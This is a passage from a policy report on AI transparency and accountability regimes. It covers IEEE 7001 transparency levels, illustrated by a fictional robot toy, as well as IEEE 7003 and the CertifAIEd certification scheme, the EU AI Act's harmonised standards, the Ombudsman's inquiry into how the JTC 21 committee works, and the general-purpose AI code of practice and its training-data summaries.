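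The equivalent exercise for an existing product is a System Transparency Assessment. The paper's example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet connection to a chatbot. An earlier risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the toy or believe it cared for them. It also found that hackers might gain access, and that investigators could learn almost nothing after an accident because the toy kept no log. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a log.

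| Group | RoboTED's level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Parents get a manual that covers the risks and how to reduce them; parents and children get an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it powers up or wakes |
| Certification agencies | 2 | The toy has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see how the maker validated it |
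| Incident investigators | 2 | The toy has a data logging system |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The maker has carried out an ethical risk assessment and can share it |

These scores show the maker fairly clearly what to do next. To reach level 2 for the public, for instance, it would have to tell visitors what the cameras record. But the maker can learn little from the scores about the psychological hazards. A lonely child may well believe that the toy cares for them, however often it says it is a robot.

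A better log could worsen one of the other hazards, because it would record life in a child's home through this toy's sensors. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and that some explanations might reveal personal information about the child.

### IEEE 7000, IEEE 7003 and CertifAIEd

IEEE 7000-2021 applies earlier, while engineers are still deciding what to build. They ask stakeholders what matters to them, rank those values and turn them into requirements they can trace through the design. They must also manage what they tell stakeholders about these choices. People's rights benefit because those affected can object to a feature before it exists, but the company still decides the final ranking.

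A system can score highly under IEEE 7001 and still be unfair, so a separate standard, IEEE 7003-2024, covers algorithmic bias. For example, a lender could log every decision and publish excellent manuals while its credit model treated recent immigrants unfairly. Under IEEE 7003, developers keep a "bias profile", a record of how they have considered bias over the system's life, including whom the system may affect and how well the data represent them. An auditor could check this record to see whether anyone had compared immigrants with other applicants.

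IEEE also runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Experts authorised by IEEE agree the scope with the developer, assess the product's risk, review the evidence and issue a mark if the evidence is good enough. The mark does not prove conformity with IEEE 7001, because the scheme's transparency criteria carry a notice that they are not an IEEE standard (IEEE, 2022).

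The assessors score evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually a pass. These scores are easy to confuse with the levels in 7001. A score of 3 under CertifAIEd means the product meets the baseline, whereas level 3 for users under 7001 means the product can explain its last action.

Even for a low-impact product, CertifAIEd's mandatory criteria include a way for users to opt out and to challenge a decision effectively, as well as public access to a summary of the design. Assessors also consider what might discourage openness, such as fear of liability or a wish to protect trade secrets. But only "users" have the rights to opt out and to challenge decisions, and that term may again exclude job applicants.

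As of 2026, IEEE also offers a lighter option, in which a licensed assessor gives the product a basic review and the company pays $499 a year to list it in a registry as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE acknowledges that this review does not meet its certification requirements, but customers who see the logo may not notice the difference.

### Who uses them

No company appears to have published a full IEEE 7001 assessment of a product it sells, and no law or public tender appears to require a particular level. Readers can submit examples of use to OECD's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but it had none in January 2026. Some companies may use the standard internally without announcing it, in which case their customers can't compare the results.

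Researchers have paid the standard more attention. The paper by Winfield and colleagues has 95 citations on the University of Bath's research portal. But both of its worked examples are fictional, and later work tends to discuss the levels without scoring real products. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes 7001 and its two uses as part of a wider study. Porter, Vinaih and Bhaskara compare 7001 with other transparency frameworks and identify risk-based tiers as a common theme.

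CertifAIEd has at least one well-documented customer, Vienna, which IEEE announced in November 2021 as the first city to earn the mark. The certificate covers only the product that the assessors examined. IEEE's European website still gave Vienna as its notable example in June 2026, which suggests that prominent customers are scarce, although the scheme has a registry of certified products. According to IEEE, 167 people in 28 countries had qualified as assessors by November 2024, but this figure measures capacity rather than demand. IEEE's October 2026 press release, *Responsible AI for Children*, promotes certification for children's AI products.

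No authority enforces IEEE 7001 or CertifAIEd. Designers and operators can assess their own systems against 7001, and scoring 0 for every group does not itself break any law. A company that fails a CertifAIEd assessment simply does not receive the mark.

### Can transparency be graded?

Winfield and colleagues concede that transparency is not a physical property like energy consumption. They argue that it can still be graded, because what an investigator can learn about the events leading to an accident ranges from nothing to a very detailed timeline, and a standard can set testable thresholds within that range. This seems right for investigators, since a log that includes the reasons for a robot's decisions is more useful than one without them, and an assessor can check which kind a robot has.

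The users' levels are harder to defend as a scale, because someone who wants to look up a warning light may prefer a manual to a simulation, even though the simulation has the higher number. It also makes no sense to add up the five scores, since a step from 1 to 2 for lawyers is not worth the same as that step for users. A product could have a high total and still be opaque to the people with the most at stake.

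A yes-or-no test can also confirm that a feature exists without showing that it helps anyone. Winfield and colleagues themselves cite research from 2020 in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) criticises the EU's AI Act for not addressing how explanations actually affect users. It also predicts that industry's influence will lead standards bodies to favour transparency that demonstrates compliance over transparency that empowers users. A manufacturer could satisfy a list of features without empowering users. One remedy would be to give twenty people the manual and test whether they can then predict what the robot will do. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would measure whether the manual serves its purpose.

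Different assessors might also disagree about the scores. In the nextVac example, certified quality management is level 1 for lawyers, but in the RoboTED example the toy gets level 2 with no mention of such a certificate. If the lawyers' levels are cumulative, as they are for most groups, an assessor could reasonably object to that score. A trial with several people scoring the same real product would show how serious the problem is, but nobody seems to have published one.

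Still, the alternatives are often vaguer. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that two other frameworks for assessing transparency consist mainly of high-level questions. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* reviewed 28 studies and found that checklists were the most common method, used in nine of them. It also found persistent gaps in benchmarking and stakeholder involvement. A specific question such as "does the log record the reasons for decisions?" is easier to answer than a general one about whether a system is explainable.

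In 2024 IEEE and its French and German partners also released a joint specification that grades AI systems on six principles, including transparency. IEEE reports that MISSION KI, a German national initiative, has used the specification in developing its own quality standards for AI.

### Do the levels fit large language models?

The developers of a large language model can inspect every number in the network, but they cannot fully explain why it produced a given answer. IEEE 7001 explicitly covers machine learning and chatbots, but its levels for users, at least in the version for robots, suit them badly. A manual can describe everything a vacuum cleaner is likely to do, but not everything a chatbot is likely to say, because a chatbot will discuss almost any subject.

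Engineers have to build the "why did you just do that?" function into a robot, whereas a chatbot will answer the question fluently with no extra work. On a simple yes-or-no test, the chatbot would reach level 3, and also level 4, since it will readily predict its own behaviour. But a language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not reflect what caused the earlier answer. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information about causes, so a careful assessor should refuse level 3 unless the developer can show that the explanations are accurate. Level 4 is easier to check, because the assessor can ask the chatbot what it would do in a hundred situations, put it in those situations and count how often its predictions were right.

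Making a chatbot transparent to investigators is easier, up to a point. Its operator can log each prompt and answer, the version of the model and any actions it took in other software, which is roughly what level 2 requires of a robot. Level 4 again requires reasons. The operator could store the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, but this too may omit what determined the result.

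It is also unclear what the assessor should score, because one model can be part of hundreds of products. IEEE 7001 applies to a system as a whole, so a bank's chatbot and a game built on the same model could get different scores. The bank may not have the training data information a certifier wants, since only the model's developer holds it. The *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, avoid some of these difficulties by concentrating on applications, which are what most consumers use. They propose an information card for each chatbot, similar to a medicine label.

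Winfield and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, agreeing that deep neural networks are a challenge to explainability but not necessarily to transparency in general. Much of what 7001 requires does not depend on explaining an output. A chatbot can identify itself as a machine, its developer can show certifiers the test results, and lawyers can read the risk assessment. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (2026), a study of what different groups need to know about generative AI, includes a scenario for people building a support chatbot. Its transparency options include public documentation, independent audits and published impact assessments, all of which are possible for a model that nobody fully understands.

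Their other reply is that an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes gaps in a machine learning system. On this view, a low score for users is an accurate warning about the chatbot, not a reason to abandon the scale. This is convincing as long as assessors enforce the honesty requirement. If they accept any fluent answer as an explanation, some of the least explainable systems on the market will get the highest scores for users.

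## The EU AI Act's harmonised standards

Companies don't have to meet any level of IEEE 7001. The standards that support the EU's AI Act are also voluntary, but once cited in the EU's Official Journal they carry a legal presumption of conformity, which IEEE's standards do not. The first of these standards, EN 18286, gained that presumption on 14 October 2026. Those on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight were still drafts in December 2026.

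### From the Act to the Official Journal

The Act's strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys and lifts.

Under Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, a provider that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable training data and document the system. It must also build in logging, give employers instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the Act.

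The articles don't define an "appropriate" level of accuracy for hiring software. Under the approach used in EU product law since 1985, legislators write the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to European standards.

The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for these standards through a standardisation request, which they can refuse. It sent its first request on AI in May 2023, before the Act was final. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871, replaced that request. It covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the Act).

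Under the request, the standards must also help to eliminate or minimise risks to fundamental rights that arise from a system's design, and CEN and CENELEC must gather expertise on rights and data protection. They can build on an international standard only if it is compatible with the Act. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because the standard has a different objective and concept of risk.

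The joint committee JTC 21 then writes the drafts. European Commission officials attend its meetings to explain the law, but they do not draft or vote. Seven officials were registered with the committee when the Commission described its role to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Five of the seven came from the unit of the Commission's AI Office that supervises how the Act is put into practice. When a draft is ready, the national standards bodies open it to public comment and vote on it.

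The Commission reviews the finished text. For AI standards, it relies on its own staff and research centre, though it uses a checklist written for outside consultants. A standard should agree with EU law without interpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that others can reproduce. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

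If the hiring software followed a cited standard on logging, an authority that suspected its logs were inadequate would have to prove it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that codes of practice do not have this effect.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. Each harmonised standard must therefore include an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and identifies any relevant ones that it covers only partly or not at all. If the standard and the Act define a term differently, the Act's definition prevails.

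Standards can also change who checks a product. Under Article 43, a provider of biometric identification software can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise, the system must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. Providers of hiring software assess their own systems whether or not they use harmonised standards.

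After a system is sold, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. A provider that breaches its duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. A provider that departs from a standard but still meets the Act cannot be fined for doing so.

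### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements and gives guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it was adopted on 12 July 2026. Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274 cited it three months later.

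EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the law, including fundamental rights, whereas quality management usually aims to satisfy customers. For example, employers who buy hiring software may be happy with a fast tool that turns away good candidates from an ethnic minority. Under EN 18286, that tool is still of poor quality, and the provider's procedures must be able to detect the problem.

Article 17 lists what a provider's quality management system must include, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design, testing and data management, and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The provider also needs procedures for reporting serious incidents and keeping records, and must set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. The Commission asked for a standard that covers every element of the article. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*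 describes the draft standard as designed to do so.

The standard also supports Article 11, which covers technical documentation, the file that an authority reads to judge whether a system complies. The Commission requested no separate standard on documentation and told CEN and CENELEC to cover Article 11 in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. Procedures can ensure that a provider writes the file and keeps it up to date. But much of the content, such as test results and human oversight measures, comes from work under other articles, for which providers had no cited standard in December 2026.

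An annex to EN 18286 covers consulting interested parties, which for hiring software could include job applicants, trade unions and equality bodies. Article 17 requires only that providers have a way of handling communication with interested parties, which they can do without asking applicants about their concerns. The annex therefore comes closer than the article to the meaningful consultation described in the UN Guiding Principles. However, it may be hard to enforce, because an authority can fine a provider only for breaching the Act.

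The legal basis of the presumption is also in some doubt. In *Article 40*, an unofficial online text of the amended provision, the presumption applies to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Articles 8 to 15. Article 17 is in Section 3, but the European Commission treats it as a requirement for which a standard can give the presumption. A provider relying on EN 18286 is probably safe in practice because the Commission cited the standard, though an opponent could raise the point in court.

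EN 18286 also fits the Commission's checklist awkwardly, because it is far from a conventional product standard. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, but EN 18286 covers quality management systems, which are mostly about the company. The Commission presumably made allowances, since the Act itself requires such a system.

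For example, suppose a provider follows EN 18286 fully, yet its software recommends 30 per cent of male applicants for an interview and 20 per cent of equally qualified women. The authority has to presume that the provider's quality management system is adequate, but not that the training data were suitable or that the provider managed the risk of discrimination properly, because those duties are in Articles 9 and 10. A buyer told that a product "follows the EU's AI standard" therefore needs to know which standard is meant to tell which duties the presumption covers.

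### The drafts on risk, logging, transparency and oversight

The two other drafts that matter most for transparency and rights are prEN 18228, which covers risk management, and prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

| Subject | Article | What the provider must do | Standard in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until what remains is acceptable | Draft |
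| Logging | 12 | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Draft |
| Transparency | 13 | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limits and known risks | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Draft |
| Quality management | 17 | Set up policies and procedures for complying with the Act | EN 18286, cited on 14 October 2026 |

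The risk management standard is likely to raise the hardest questions about rights. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers are used to applying this definition to injuries, where a one-in-a-million chance of a broken finger may be acceptable. It is less clear what an acceptable chance of discrimination would be, or how to weigh it against the benefit of quicker hiring. A standard could leave the provider to decide, which would give little guidance, or specify an answer that a court might reject.

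The requested transparency standard covers information for deployers, so the employer who buys the hiring software would learn how accurate it is and when to distrust it. Job applicants depend on other parts of the Act. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, and Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. The Commission's request covers neither article, nor the rights assessment that Article 27 requires of some deployers, so even if JTC 21 delivers every requested standard, employers will have no harmonised standard for explaining a rejection.

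JTC 21 is far behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission set a new deadline of 31 August 2025 because the subject was complex and new. The Commission adopted the request containing that deadline only ten weeks before it fell. The committee missed the deadline for every standard it still had to finish, including EN 18286, which came out more than ten months late.

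The quality of the drafts was one reason. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them, and the European Commission reported problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. These were basic design problems that experts could not fix by rewording a few sentences. The Commission's demand for clear, testable requirements also makes consensus harder, because participants can agree on a vague clause while disagreeing about what it means.

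In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A draft that wins the vote after public comment can now be published without a separate final vote. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 took over the most delayed drafts, which would return to the working groups for consultation once finished. The measures save months, but national bodies lose a chance to reject the final wording, and fewer people make the detailed choices. Organisations with one part-time expert may find it especially hard to influence a text that a small group is rewriting quickly.

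Lawmakers have meanwhile delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. When the Act entered into force in August 2024, these rules were due to apply after two or three years, according to JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, weeks before the first of the original dates, 2 August 2026.

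The case for postponement is that providers would otherwise have had to comply with general requirements before anyone had agreed on the details. Large companies could have paid lawyers and engineers to work out how to comply, but small ones would have struggled. However, the delay leaves people subject to these systems less protected. A job applicant whom hiring software treats unfairly in early 2027 can use discrimination or data protection law, but cannot expect an authority to penalise the provider for poor risk management under the AI Act.

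The new dates leave little slack. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the risk management standard takes as long to cite, CEN and CENELEC must adopt it by about the end of August 2027 for the citation to be in place when the duties begin. Providers would then have no time to adapt their products to it. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

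If a standard never arrives or is too weak, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules, which also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that it might issue guidance to fill gaps. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform standardisation would clarify when it can use common specifications and allow interim outputs to support conformity. Providers might then be able to use work on a standard before it is finished.

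### Who sits in JTC 21

There are no official public statistics on who the committee's experts work for. The membership list on the committee's internal platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

The best available figure on the makeup of JTC 21 comes from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched on 14 March 2025. The European Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This contradicts the common view that industry has a majority, but the evidence is weak. The Commission gave no response rate and no separate share for each category, and outsiders cannot access the full results. "Independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients, in which case the figure would understate industry's influence.

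Even an accurate headcount would not show how much influence each participant has. Someone whose employer pays them to follow the drafting full-time can attend every meeting and propose wording, while a volunteer may manage one meeting a month. The EU funds some participation to reduce this gap. Its StandICT.eu programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts in information technology standards, according to the European Commission. That averages roughly €8,000 each, which helps with travel but would not support anyone through years of drafting.

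EU law also recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standardisation, and all four follow JTC 21. The table shows their funding for standards work on every subject, not only AI.

| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized companies | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment | €1.65 million |
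| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups and co-chairs the inclusiveness group | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Chairs the inclusiveness group and is active in several working groups | €366,000 |

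A business association leads the group drafting some of the most important standards. Its members are small companies, whose interests often differ from those of the largest AI developers, but they also have a reason to keep compliance cheap. Participants that specialise in rights include the children's rights organisation 5Rights, Algorithm Audit and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies vote.

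Outsiders can follow some of this through the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which ETUC coordinates for about 500 subscribers. But the newsletter says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing who said what, or whom that person works for, without consent. For example, a committee member could not publicly name a company that argued for weaker logging requirements unless it consented.

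### Should a technical committee decide questions about rights?

The AI Act differs from most of the EU's digital laws in its approach. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts the Act with the General Data Protection Regulation and the laws on online platforms, and traces its method to product safety law. Many legal scholars object to using that method to protect fundamental rights.

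Toy safety illustrates their objection. Under EU safety standards, no loose part of a toy for a small child may fit inside a cylinder about as wide as a child's throat. Anyone with the cylinder can check this in seconds, and everyone agrees that children should not choke. There is no comparable test for discrimination, because EU law sometimes allows an employer to justify a practice that disadvantages women if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

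Suppose the hiring software gives extra points for experience of heavy lifting, and so recommends fewer women. This might be lawful for a warehouse job but not for an office job. A standard that allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points would wrongly approve some office tools and wrongly reject some warehouse tools. If engineers in JTC 21 chose the figure, they would also be making a decision that legislators and judges normally make.

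The Commission's checklist makes it difficult for the committee to avoid numbers. Drafters must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and they must not interpret legal requirements. Setting a fixed limit interprets discrimination law, while telling providers to keep the gap "acceptable" leaves them a great deal of choice. The European Ombudsman similarly said in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) that the standards bodies must make discretionary choices about fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

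The Commission replies that it checks every standard before citing it, and can refuse to cite one that does not provide the protection the Act requires. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The presumption of conformity is also rebuttable, so a provider whose tool breaks discrimination law cannot escape liability by showing that it followed a standard.

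These are real safeguards, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the drafters have followed the correct procedure and the text aligns with the law. The most important choices about rights may look technical. One is whether to compare groups by the tool's error rates or by how many people it recommends, since the same software can pass one test and fail the other. An official could find either test compatible with the Act and leave the committee's choice in place.

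Rights experts could help the committee notice such choices. In January 2026 CEN and CENELEC reached an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises EU institutions and national governments. The agency can bring knowledge that engineers lack. The Commission's request requires the standards bodies to obtain such knowledge, though not necessarily from the agency. The agency has no vote on a standard, so its influence depends on whether the drafters take its advice.

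Critics also have to say what should replace the standards. Without a standard, each provider would decide alone what counts as an acceptable risk to rights, and an authority would learn its reasoning only during an inspection. This would be less open than setting the criteria in a text that went through public comment. Under common specifications, the Commission, a public institution, would decide, but it would need the same technical expertise, much of which is in industry.

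The compromise suggested for ISO/IEC 42001 would also suit these standards. They would require companies to measure and report an effect without limiting its size, and legislators and courts would decide how large an effect is lawful. The Commission already takes roughly this approach to accuracy. It has requested standards that make providers choose suitable measures, test against them reliably and declare the results. For discrimination, the committee would still have to use judgement in choosing groups and measures, so its membership would still matter.

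### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies business lobbying, tried to find out who was making these judgements. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. It complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July. The Commission replied on 28 August that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

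The group could have asked the Commission to reconsider, but did not. In its complaint, it raised the missing documents and also called for the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working papers to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice supported its case. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over the stone beneath a building in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, citing the Commission's detailed monitoring of the drafting process. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free access to standards on toys and nickel. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them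 because people need to be able to read the law.

Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter (Anjinho, 2025), she put detailed questions to the European Commission and asked to inspect its documents. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and check the result, but argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It therefore argued that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. It also said it must refuse access to preparatory papers because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

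On this reading, members of the public gain a right to read a standard just after their best chance to change it has passed. Being able to comment on a draft during the public enquiry partly makes up for this, but they cannot see which arguments the committee had already rejected, or who made them. The Commission says it holds no documents on affiliations, but five officials from the responsible AI Office unit can log in to JTC 21's folders, so the Commission can see the process but cannot pass on what it sees.

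The Commission also rejected the comparison with its expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this rule to the committee would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the rule, but a weak argument against publishing affiliations, since a company's engineer could be listed with their employer and stay on the committee. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards.

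Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Court had taken no position on whether the public interest might also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

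The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration, and announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

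The decision supports the Commission's claim that its review is more than a formality, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish a list of experts. The Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions, not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, and her suggestions are not binding. The Commission has some leverage because it writes the standardisation requests and helps to fund the work. When the current request expires in February 2027, the Commission could make openness about experts' employers and clients a condition of the next one.

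## The EU codes of practice for general-purpose models and AI-generated content

JTC 21 is drafting standards for high-risk systems such as hiring software. The supplier of that software may well have built it on a general-purpose AI model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many tasks and be used in many products. The AI Act has separate rules for the developers of these models, and others for AI-generated content. As of December 2026, the EU has no harmonised standard for either and relies instead on two voluntary codes of practice, one published in July 2025 for general-purpose models and one in June 2026 for marking and labelling AI-generated content.

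### What a signature changes

Independent experts wrote the general-purpose code in about ten months, far less time than a European standard usually takes. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on three drafts, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, two months late. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then endorsed it as an adequate way for developers to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

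The Act lets developers rely on a code to show compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Signing creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A developer that doesn't sign has the same obligations but must show in another adequate way that it meets them. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

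Unlike a cited harmonised standard, a code does not give a presumption of conformity. If the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, suspects that a signatory's documentation is incomplete, the company can show that it followed the code, but the Office can still make its own assessment of the evidence. Signing may help a developer that has broken the rules, because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

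### The Model Documentation Form

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. These developers have to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including threats to fundamental rights, so the code involves a kind of rights assessment, but only for a handful of companies.

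Under the transparency chapter, a signatory completes a Model Documentation Form by the time it releases a model. The form records the model's size and design, the inputs it accepts, its licence, the uses the signatory intends or forbids, and how the signatory trained it, on what data, and with how much computing power and energy. The signatory must keep the form up to date and store old versions for ten years after the model's release. The form shows who is entitled to each item.

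| Audience | What they can get | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Any item on the form, and further information if it needs it | A request that gives the legal basis and the reason |
| National authorities | The items marked for them | A request through the AI Office |
| Companies that build on the model | The items they need to use it properly, such as its inputs and outputs, its licence, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data | A request to the developer, which normally has 14 days to answer |
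| The public | Contact details for making requests | The developer's website |

A supplier of CV-screening software could use the form to check whether the developer permits its model to be used in hiring and what the developer did about identifiable biases in the training data. But the form doesn't require the developer to compare how the model treats men and women, so the supplier would have to run that test itself. Job applicants have no right to this information, though the code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form.

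Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a rival could learn a lot from a full account of how a developer trained its model. But outsiders then have to trust that the Office asks for the form, reads it and acts on it.

### The public summary of training content

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, whether or not the developer has signed the code. The European Commission confirms that this includes developers who release their models under open-source licences, most of whom the Act excuses from the documentation duties. The summary should help people exercise their rights, for example under copyright or data protection law.

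The AI Office published a six-page template for the summary on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three sections. The first identifies the developer, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists the developer's data sources, including public and private datasets, content scraped from websites, data from users, and synthetic data generated by other AI models. The third covers how the developer respected limits on data mining and removed illegal content.

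The developer must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It must name the websites from which it scraped the most content, usually the top 10 per cent. Small companies need only name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 websites, whichever is lower. A developer can describe some private datasets in general terms unless their use is already public knowledge.

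Suppose the owner of a small cookery website wants to know whether a developer copied her recipes. The summary probably won't name her site, because it is unlikely to be in the top 10 per cent. But the summary must name the developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages. This may be the most useful part of the summary for her, because she can search her server's records for that name and block the crawler in future.

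Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for letting developers give broad ranges for the size and composition of their data when they could give exact figures. Exact figures would matter more to researchers than to the owner of the cookery site, who would learn nothing from an exact word count.

The duty to publish summaries has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for models already on the market. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that a developer might pass off a new model as an update to an old one and so gain two years.

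### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the general-purpose code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code for general-purpose models in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act's wording is general, and the code turns it into specific steps. The code's drafters would say these steps only help companies meet duties they already have, but a company that thinks the law requires less has a reason not to sign.

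Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Both companies must still publish a summary of their training content.

### How much developers disclose

For a year, the largest developers mostly ignored this duty. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled a summary but didn't claim to be one. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published summaries that spring.

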